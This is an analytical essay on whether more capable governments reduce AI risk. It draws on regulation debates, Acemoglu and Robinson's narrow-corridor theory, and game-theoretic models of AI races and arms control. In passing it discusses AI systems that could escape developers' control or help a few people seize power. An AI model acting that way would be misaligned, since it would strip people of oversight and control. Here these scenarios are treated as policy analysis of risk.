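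When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate in 2023, one senator quoted his warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence and suggested that he might have meant jobs. Tabarrok also thinks that even successful campaigns can backfire. In the 1970s environmentalists won a powerful law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects. Tabarrok says that oil, gas and highways now have exemptions that solar farms and high-speed rail lack, so the law makes it harder to cut emissions.

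That last example complicates the debate about state capacity, because the California essay treats endless environmental review as a sign that the state has too little capacity. Well-organised interests bent the rules, and the state also became worse at building things. A more capable government would build railways and solar farms sooner, and probably highways too.

In an online reply to Tabarrok, David Mathers argued that a government could leave private AI companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so fear of militarization is no reason to oppose rules for companies. Such rules might even slow military AI, since commercial laboratories do much of the underlying research. Another commenter, tlevin, said Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate badly by default, not that campaigning for particular rules does harm. To show that, Tabarrok would have to explain why AI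 rules would turn out like the environmental review law and not like the bans on leaded petrol or on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Another commenter, Mjreard, compared AI policy with German energy policy. Mjreard argued that the people who promoted German solar research in the early 2000s achieved a great deal even if the country's overall energy policy was bad, because the alternative was a bad policy without that research. Tabarrok accepted this point but still thought public fear of AI could lend support to bad rules as well as good ones.

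These replies defend particular regulations well. They give less support to the claim that governments should become more competent in general, because a general improvement strengthens whatever a government would do by default. Mathers is right that regulation is not a single dial, but general competence is much closer to one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supports regulating AI, made the same distinction. He said that he would not use a megaphone to call for more AI regulation of every kind, and proposed specific duties instead, such as making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do. The legal scholar Peter Salib takes a similar position in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (2025). He is sceptical of AI regulation in general but defends targeted rules against catastrophes.

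Kokotajlo mainly argued that a world with no regulation of very advanced AI is even more likely to end badly. The researcher Richard Ngo replied that this depends on how dangerous AI is. Rules strict enough to satisfy someone who puts the chance of disaster above 80% might themselves cause a disaster, either through totalitarianism or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Suppose that such rules halve the danger from AI but add a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 80% should accept them, because they remove 40 percentage points of risk, but someone who puts it at 10% should refuse, because they remove only 5.

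Private companies, the alternative to government, also have bad incentives. The commenter cousin_it asked why anyone would entrust humanity's survival to firms that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do think ahead, because the price of an asset reflects its future. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. This argument applies to damage to the farm itself but not to harm to strangers, which lowers a company's value only if someone can make the company pay, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

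In 2024 Tabarrok wrote that no government would consider rules against AI systems that act against human interests, a claim that now looks wrong. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, replied at the time that the institute was already studying that danger. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to report certain AI incidents. However, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. The rule's aim seems good but its execution weak, and a more capable regulator would help.

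### Whether competence improves aims

People who favour broad improvements can reply that most institutions already have decent aims. Lizka V finds this plausible, because institutions exist to benefit somebody and few set out to hurt anyone. Many also promote economic growth while pursuing their own ends. Lizka V's best guess is that institutions are at least slightly well aligned on average. But a few could do overwhelming harm, for example by running experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Lizka V knew of no analysis that ruled this out.

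For AI, the reply is strongest for misuse, because almost every government wants to prevent a man-made pandemic and many have police who could improve. The reply is much weaker for the race to build frontier AI, where the aims of two governments matter far more than those of the other 190 or so. It is weaker still for tyranny, because one determined ruler is enough to bring it about.

Lizka V sees no clear argument for the more ambitious reply that reasoning well leads institutions towards better aims, and draws a comparison with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that AI systems will not necessarily come to share similar goals as they become more intelligent. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think it unlikely that most people would come to understand what is good and be motivated to pursue it, even with advice from superintelligent AI. They think much of today's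 moral agreement is instrumental, meaning that people agree because it serves their other goals, and that past moral progress may have been partly luck.

Governments do not need better values to adopt better plans, though. A government that wrongly believes it can control a powerful AI system has a selfish reason to stop once it learns that it can't. Better reasoning should therefore reduce the risk of losing control, at least when the danger is clear enough to outweigh the fear of falling behind. It gives no similar reason to expect less risk from a ruler who wants permanent power and correctly learns that AI would help. It could also make war less likely by clarifying the costs of an attack, or more likely by revealing a temporary military advantage.

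Some technical reforms change what a government aims at. Lizka V cites a framework by Marie Buhl and Tom Barnes that scores features of democracy out of ten by how far reformers should maximise them. They gave 8 to choosing representatives who accurately reflect what voters want, largely because this seemed to reduce the risks of great-power war and authoritarianism. They gave voter competence 10 and responsiveness 6. A better voting system could improve a government's aims without anyone lobbying for particular values. But if voters want their country to win an AI race whatever the risks, an accurate system will select politicians who want that too.

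Reformers also hope that better-run governments will be more transparent and so less corrupt, which would help with some AI problems. An official who cannot take bribes is less likely to let an unsafe model through, and public reports make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous project. The Federation of American Scientists credits the US government with producing regular inventories of its AI uses since 2021, but warns that opaque purchases from vendors can leave an agency unaware of what tools it has bought. Transparency helps least with military and intelligence work, much of which is secret by design. Honest officials would also carry out a harmful policy, such as a surveillance programme, more faithfully than corrupt ones.

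All of these replies assume that aims and competence are separate, though each may influence the other. Roosevelt Forward's *Building the Government We Need* rejects the idea that state capacity is a policy-neutral quantity that reformers can turn up or down, and ties it closely to democratic values. How a state becomes more capable can change what it does. Soldiers and civil servants sometimes resist unlawful orders, and LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that replacing them with AI could weaken this check on a president. An office staffed by AI might work faster and make fewer errors, but the aims it serves in practice would move closer to the president's own.

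A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog therefore asks for "Goldilocks state capacity", enough to deliver good policies and settle disputes but too little to impose many bad ones without pushback. The idea is attractive, but a state with a single level of strength can use it for bad policies as well as good ones, so the pushback has to come from people outside the government or from parts of the state that its leaders do not control.

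## The case that the effect depends on checks on the state

Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* presents one influential theory of where this pushback comes from. It plots a country's history as a path on a graph. The vertical axis is the power of the state, which is close to state capacity, and the horizontal axis is the power of society, meaning how well people outside the government can organise, protest and hold their rulers to account. In this theory, liberty survives only in a narrow corridor around the diagonal, where the two are roughly in balance. If this is right, making a state more capable could be good or bad, depending on where the country starts and whether society gains strength too.

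### Leviathans and the Red Queen

Acemoglu and Robinson call the state a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book. In an interview with Prospect magazine, Robinson gave China as an example of a despotic Leviathan, a strong state that dominates society, and Yemen as an example of an absent one, where society dominates a state too weak to keep order. Switzerland has a shackled Leviathan, a strong state that an equally strong society keeps in check. Colombia has a paper Leviathan, a state that has a constitution and ministries but can't enforce its decisions.

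People without an effective state are not necessarily free, because their communities often use restrictive customs to prevent violence. *The Narrow Corridor* calls these customs the "cage of norms", according to MIT News. A state can free people from them, but then someone has to restrain the state.

State and society can also strengthen each other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* where everyone must run to stay in place. The sociologist Charles Tilly described a British example. Between 1758 and 1833, as the state raised more revenue and hired more staff, protest grew from local disputes into national campaigns run by associations.

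In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) turned the idea into a mathematical model. An elite that controls the state has capacity *s*, society has capacity *x*, and each capacity decays unless its side keeps investing in it. The two sides compete for the country's income, and the elite wins if *s* ≥ *x* + *σ*, where *σ* represents luck and is most likely to be near zero.

Extra capacity raises a side's chance of winning most when the sides are evenly matched. Suppose luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, an invented figure. If the sides are equal, adding 0.1 to the elite's capacity raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 63%. If the elite is already 0.6 ahead, the same addition raises its chance only from about 98% to 99%, so it has little reason to make the effort. Society would gain only two or three percentage points from the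 same effort, so it gives up too. In the model, a side with very little capacity also finds it harder to build more.

If the elite and society start evenly matched, both keep investing until they reach their maximum capacity. If the elite starts far ahead, society's capacity falls to zero and the state stops growing before it reaches the maximum. If society starts far ahead, the state withers away. Shackled states end up more capable than despotic ones because a despot faces no competition from society that would make it keep investing.

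This fits Mann's view that Britain mobilized more fully in the Second World War than the dictatorships did. Acemoglu and Robinson's own figures are less reliable. They estimate taxes in 1860 at about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. But the Swiss central government collected only about 1.8%, and they inferred the rest from the large share of local taxes in modern Switzerland because they had no figures for the cantons. The model's three outcomes also depend on both sides being fairly short-sighted. If both care enough about the future, every country ends up in the corridor.

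A foreign threat can affect similar countries differently. The Habsburgs' attempts to control the Swiss cantons pushed them to form a stronger union, which their assemblies kept in check. After the Thirty Years' War devastated Brandenburg-Prussia, its ruler built up an army and a tax service, overrode the representative assemblies and intimidated or arrested leading opponents. Constant war with the Ottomans was not enough to create a state in Montenegro, where the clans revolted when the prince tried to raise taxes in 1853.

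An AI race could have similarly mixed effects, since it would give each government a reason to gather more power. The model predicts that, of two countries with equally strong societies under the same pressure, the one with the stronger state is more likely to become despotic. State capacity built in calm times could therefore make a later emergency more dangerous, unless society had also grown stronger.

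### How AI could upset the balance

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, or people outside government could adopt it faster than the state, which could then lose its authority.

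Both dangers appear in individual official decisions. US tax authorities audit many low earners who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for the existing software. Better AI could consider each person's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But cheap monitoring could also lead officials to enforce every minor rule. In 2022 Tesla recalled self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Few people would want the police to punish every driver who did the same. People could also use AI to create false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow.

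The next level is the agency. Bullock and colleagues describe a "system-level bureaucracy", in which software makes most routine decisions and few officials deal with the public. AGI could extend this to decisions that now require judgement. Agencies might then follow instructions more faithfully, whether those came from a legislature or a despot. A very small number of people could end up running the system unless someone deliberately designs it to share control. A faulty model could also repeat the same mistake across many agencies, and nobody can punish an AI system as they would an official.

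AI could also change how citizens influence the government. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could express their views on far more questions than anyone has time to vote on. They also praise the social network X's Community Notes, which has public code and favours corrections supported by users with different politics. But an inaccurate or manipulated twin would misrepresent its owner, and people who leave politics to their twins may get out of practice at organising. That would weaken society even if the government heard more opinions. AI could also weaken the state, because hostile groups could use it to disrupt elections or coordinate an insurgency.

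Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, human oversight of automated decisions and new ways for citizens to take part. In a summary for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock compares the task to walking a high wire, because adopting AI too slowly would help criminals and adopting it too quickly would invite surveillance. The recommendations are reasonable, but human approval is a weak safeguard if, as Niu fears, busy officials approve whatever polished draft they receive. The paper describes how each kind of failure could happen but doesn't estimate how likely either is, so a government can't use it to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

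### Why the same technology affects states differently

Samuel Hammond had already discussed state failure in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay series. He compares AI to the printing press, which helped English dissenters find each other before the civil war of the 1640s. The internet later helped protesters bring down governments in the Arab Spring. China's rulers watched those revolts, invested more in online surveillance and prevented a similar revolt in China.

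Hammond's explanation is that information technology changes how hard it is to monitor people, and states differ in how well they can use it. He cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. A capable state with few legal limits can use AI in the same way to extend its reach. In a slow or weak state, companies, criminals and protesters may have better tools than the government does.

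Liberal governments may fall behind private actors partly because of their own checks. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the US constitution would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face. In his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond expects governments that feel threatened in this way to be tempted by totalitarian measures. A state could then go from too weak to too strong without settling in between. A state can also go from too strong to too weak. Democracy Digest's *The Narrow Corridor* notes that Iraq's state disintegrated when Saddam Hussein fell and was not replaced by one with checks on its power.

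Hammond also imagines what would happen if the US government hardly adapted. By 2040 the world consists of police states and monarchies, failed states, and a few open societies with advanced digital governments like Estonia's. Strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours. In the last scene published by the Foundation for American Innovation, engineers in a private city are about to switch on a superintelligent AI, and no government can stop them. The scenario illustrates one possible path, and the growth in federal AI use since 2023 already departs from it a little. But it shows how a weak state could raise the risk of losing control of AI even if nobody in government wanted to race.

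### What the theory predicts

A simple version of the theory makes different predictions for different countries. Suppose that liberty survives as long as the scores for state and society, each out of ten, are no more than two points apart. (The numbers are invented.)

| Country | Society | State | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | State gains 2 | Enters the corridor |
| B | 6 | 7 | State gains 2 | Leaves the corridor |
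| B | 6 | 7 | State gains 2, society gains 1 | Stays in the corridor |
| C | 3 | 8 | State gains 1 | Moves further away |

Country A would also become better at stopping terrorists from misusing AI. Country C might too, but its risk of lasting tyranny would also increase. Under the theory, a country like B should adopt reforms that strengthen society along with the state, such as publishing reports of AI failures or giving courts and legislatures their own technical experts.

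Formal safeguards may not be enough. Acemoglu says in MIT Technology Review's *The fragility of freedom* that liberty comes from people mobilizing to defend it, not from checks and balances or clever institutional design. An inspector inside the government therefore needs unions, journalists or voters who will protest if a president ignores the inspector's findings. That pressure could fade if AI made rulers less dependent on citizens' work and support.

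Holding state capacity constant is not safe either. A critical review from the Cato Institute notes that, in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, a country stays in the corridor only if the state's power keeps growing along with society's. A review from the Independent Institute objects that Acemoglu and Robinson too readily treat statelessness as lawlessness, when some stateless communities govern themselves quite well. This objection is fair for local disputes but less persuasive for AI, because a community that settles its own disputes still can't inspect a distant data centre or contain an engineered virus.

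### Placing countries on the graph

The book describes countries' paths but does not plot them. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) plots them for 12 countries, using four AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. For each decade, a model listed the main events and trends, then scored the state and society from 0 to 10, using fixed descriptions of each score and its own scores for earlier decades. The exercise cost about $15.

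The models put most countries where the book would. Britain stayed in the corridor from 1789 to 2020, while the state came to dominate in China after 1949 and in Iran after 1979. Chile left the corridor with the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. Lebanon and Somalia had societies much stronger than their states. Songhori had expected Zambia to be a paper Leviathan, but the models put it in the corridor.

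The models agreed moderately well about changes from one decade to the next. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.7 for both state and society. Songhori also compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a database of expert ratings. For Chinese society, the rank correlation was 0.89 for the scores themselves and 0.66 for changes between decades. For changes in state power, the correlations were only 0.04 for France and 0.07 for Britain, partly because the V-Dem measure, a state's authority over its territory, barely changes in established states.

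These results give the theory little independent support. The models had almost certainly been trained on V-Dem, as Songhori acknowledges, and they could also reproduce claims from the book. When one model listed events in Britain in the 1830s, it added that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the period as an example of balanced growth. That note then went into the prompt for the scores, which likewise showed state and society both rising. Songhori also drew the corridor's edges only as an illustration, so there was no exact boundary for deciding whether a country was inside it. The method may give historians an inexpensive first draft, but it can't yet show whether balance between state and society causes liberty.

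### Explanation or description

If we call a society strong because its people are free, we can't then use its strength to explain their freedom. The economist Avinash Dixit raises a related problem in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (2021). He admires the historical range of Acemoglu and Robinson's book but argues that they should break "state" and "society" into parts and address counterexamples. Their types of Leviathan are also hard to apply consistently. Robinson gives Lebanon as an example of an absent Leviathan, while Songhori classes it as a paper Leviathan.

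AI companies make Dixit's point more pressing. A company that refuses to build surveillance tools acts as part of society and restrains the state. The same company could later help a president stay in power, or become powerful enough to ignore both voters and officials. Adding its strength to society's score would make state and society look balanced even if ordinary citizens had little power.

The theory is more convincing when society's strength can be measured before the outcome is known. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, from Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites the political scientist Eva Bellin's comparison of Tunisia and Egypt in the Arab Spring. Tunisia had a powerful, independent trade union and became a democracy. Egypt's rulers had already repressed or co-opted such groups, and its transition failed. But Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021, so a strong union did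 not protect democracy for long.

The book also predicts that China will not reach the forefront of the world economy under its despotic state. Chinese AI companies are only months behind the American leaders, which counts against this prediction but doesn't refute it, because the prediction is about the long run. The corridor seems more useful for reminding us to ask who gains power from a reform than for forecasting which countries will stay free.

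### Restraint at home and abroad

Both players in Acemoglu and Robinson's model live in the same country, and foreign rivals appear only as a source of pressure, so the model gives no reason to expect a shackled state to act with restraint abroad. Foreigners endangered by an arms race can't vote or strike in the country that is racing. The United States and Britain had elections, courts and a free press, yet both raced to build nuclear weapons.

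If shackled states become the most capable, they may also be the most formidable competitors. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Narrow Corridor* treats the book of the same name as an account of how a democracy can become cohesive enough to project power abroad. On that reading, a country that stays in the corridor is safer for its own citizens but could speed up an AI race.

Domestic checks can still help when citizens would suffer from their government's choices. Voters may object to high military spending, or to building an AI system that could escape its developers' control. They have less reason to object to a race that they think their country is winning, and little chance to object to anything kept secret. Rivalry can also weaken the checks, as it did in Prussia, so an AI race could turn a shackled state into a despotic one.

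## Whether capable states race faster or restrain themselves better

A government can end up in an arms race it never wanted. Suppose country A builds an AI system to protect its computer networks. Officials in country B can't tell whether the system could also break into their networks, so they build one too, and A then has a reason to build a better one. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI that looks for security flaws meets at least the second condition, because attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw.

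State capacity worsens the dilemma because rivals respond to what a state could do as well as to what it wants. They would worry little about a superintelligence project in a country that couldn't keep its power stations running. A race for a new technology can lead to war, as a race to stockpile tanks can. It also adds a danger that ordinary arms races mostly lack, because countries that hurry to build something they poorly understand may cause a disaster without any war.

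### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this second danger mathematically. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

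Suppose teams A and B know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and B can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3. Winning that way is worth just under 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B has no reason to cut. If A chose 0.8 instead, B could win with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is better for B than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it would get by letting A win. A therefore stops at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

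In general, if the gap between the two is Δ, B gains by racing when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader's safety level is therefore the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Absolute capability does not affect it, as these variations on the example show.

| Change | A | B | Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
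| Both gain 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Only A gains 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only B gains 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both gain 50% | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Enmity rises to 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

Under this model, a race becomes more dangerous when the follower catches up, but not necessarily when both rivals become more competent. Equal absolute gains leave the risk unchanged, and equal percentage gains reduce it because they widen the gap. A reform that helps the United States build AI would therefore lower the risk while the country leads, and the same reform in China would raise it, at least until China was well ahead. The formula doesn't account for which country is more democratic.

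The result changes a little if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each then chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + *e*. A team that secretly becomes more capable takes more care, since it is more likely to win anyway. But if both teams know they have gained the same amount, the gain again has no effect on safety. The original version draws each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. If the whole range moves up, the same equations make safety depend on how far a team is above the new minimum, and that distance hasn't changed.

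The next table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. Extra teams can make it safer when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to come first. The race is safest when teams know nothing about their chances, since they have less reason to gamble. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their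 own.

The model fixes capability at the start, so it can't show how timing affects risk. Two governments that both become better at building AI will reach dangerous systems earlier, with less safety research to draw on. The model also leaves out agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity through joint projects and shared technology, and might then agree to be safer than the race would otherwise allow. A state needs some competence to carry out such projects or make such agreements.

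### What rivals know about each other

In real races a small lead does not guarantee victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model. Two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, again capability minus safety, and state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins about 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and about 88% if *m* is 20. In the limit of infinite *m*, the leader always wins and the model reduces to the original.

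More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution reduces a state's chance of winning by more. States that discover they are far apart race less hard, since the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. In the simulations, which assume high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until *m* reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous well before the leader is certain to win.

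This matters for state capacity because better intelligence services move a country from private knowledge towards public knowledge. The race for intercontinental missiles shows why that could help. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that honest disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the model predicts that a country will relax when it discovers a huge lead, and by their own figures the United States went on to have more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

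Their example of close rivals is the space race. Each side knew the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress until Sputnik went up in October 1957. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to the American programme, which launched its first satellite four months later. If American intelligence had been better, the rush might have begun sooner.

AI in 2026 looks more like the space race than the missile race, because Chinese companies are only months behind. The model implies that better intelligence about each other would make both sides less careful if a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world, and would calm them down if it couldn't. The model does not yet include theft by intelligence services. Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, and a country that stole a leading AI model's weights would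 narrow the gap immediately. A leading state that is good at guarding secrets may therefore do more for safety than a state that is good at discovering them.

Two extensions of the model give more worrying results. In the first, both states run risky tests before either wins, so the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit, so both take fewer. This seems closer to AI development than a single dangerous launch does, since companies train and release systems all the time. The second extension lets governments differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies fear it more, and find that a democracy facing an autocracy takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. Domestic checks would make a democracy more careful, but less so when its rival is careless.

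Reasonable assumptions about the same race can lead to opposite conclusions, so it is unclear how far to trust these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high, the reverse of the rule that the leader's safety grows with its lead. The models are more useful for identifying which facts matter (the gap, the enmity and how much a lead is worth) than for determining whether a more capable state makes the world safer.

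### The argument over a national superintelligence project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence before anyone else. The case for it rests on the belief that the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate every other country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Supporters think that China would race whatever the United States did, and that a democratic lead would protect other free countries. A wide lead could also give the front-runner time to slow down and work on safety, as the first race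 model implies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead".

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a US project to build superintelligence first would defeat its own purpose. The paper accepts two assumptions that the project's supporters need, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments care about survival and understand what is at stake. It then argues that these assumptions imply three dangers, each of which the United States would have to overcome to win.

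The first risk is war, because a nuclear power that saw its rival close to total military superiority might bomb or hack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid this if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but enormous data centres that draw enormous amounts of power are hard to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare months for safety. The United States would also lose its lead if China could steal the results, yet preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

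The next danger is loss of control. Rivals could catch up if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage probably requires very sudden improvement, which would leave developers the least time to work out how to control the system. If nobody could control an AI able to defeat the world's armies, the result would be a catastrophe.

Even a perfectly obedient AI system would give the people who control it a decisive advantage over the rest of their country. The project to build it would have escaped public scrutiny because it had to be fast and secret, and a few officials or executives could then overrule Congress and the courts. The United States might lose the democracy it was racing to protect, even if it beat China.

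This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions with confidence. It is weaker against a more modest supporter who thinks that AI will bring a large but not decisive advantage. In that case, a state would have less reason to bomb a rival's data centre but would still have a fairly ordinary reason to want the lead. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that seeking a general technological advantage over China need not involve a race to superintelligence. In practice the two goals may be hard to separate, because the models that companies sell for office work are also the ones closest to superintelligence.

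*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, includes conflicting views on how dangerous the race is. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, because nobody could test the attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys or keep its command systems off any network. If he is right, the decisive advantage is mostly an illusion. Karl Mueller explains in his chapter that this may not reduce the danger much, because leaders act on what they believe, and a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still attack.

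Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself causes the harm because it makes companies and countries cut corners, and says companies already do. Under the information model, both could be right about different stages, because openness helps while progress is uncertain and a lead is worth little, but late in a close race it may only confirm to both sides that they have to hurry.

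If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their payoff table fits this description only if it is read as giving each state 10 when both hold back and 1 when both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, a treaty's inspections could be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

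The bar is low because of the invented numbers. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 50% confident. Carlsmith gives a more detailed example in which humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your country rushes to superintelligence, 60% if the rival gets there first and 10% if neither rushes. Let a surviving world led by your country be worth 1, one led by the rival *v*, and extinction 0. If neither side rushes, assume the surviving world is halfway between the two, so mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, so holding back is better if *v* is more than 1/9. Rushing against a rival that is holding back is therefore better only for someone who thinks a world led by the rival would be almost as bad as extinction.

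Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the risk of losing control of AI will race regardless and won't want an agreement. A more competent state helps here only if it can find out that the risk is real and convince the president.

### Promises that need a strong state

If both governments want to slow down, each has to promise something it can deliver, which a weak state can't do. A president who agreed to limit the largest training runs would need officials who knew where the data centres were, engineers who could tell a forbidden run from a permitted one, and courts that could stop a company worth over a trillion dollars. Without them, the other government would be relying on companies that hadn't signed the agreement. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic rules, but less so than about international ones, because national governments already exist to set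 and enforce rules at home. One of the main purposes of states is to get private actors to do what none of them will do alone, and AI's reliance on chips from a very specific supply chain gives governments a means of control.

Each side must also check that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to spot the giant data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into the chips could also help. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying without giving away its military secrets. Inspection works best when the forbidden technology is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't widely used in the economy.

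Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would pass this test. Vaynman herself is less sure about AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and inspectors would have to look into nearly everything. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware, and rewards members with market access. The more pessimistic view has held up better so far, since the most capable systems of 2026 are commercial products that write software and answer questions, and their makers use the same models to help build the next ones. Satellites would also be less useful for monitoring if cheaper methods let developers spread training over many small sites.

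Either scheme would need unusually competent governments. This is the best argument that capable states restrain themselves better, and it has merit. But the same abilities also help states race. A satellite service that can count a rival's data centres can also pick targets, and officials who know how to catch a hidden training run also know how to hide one. Capacity makes restraint possible, but it doesn't make restraint more attractive than racing. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of technical means.

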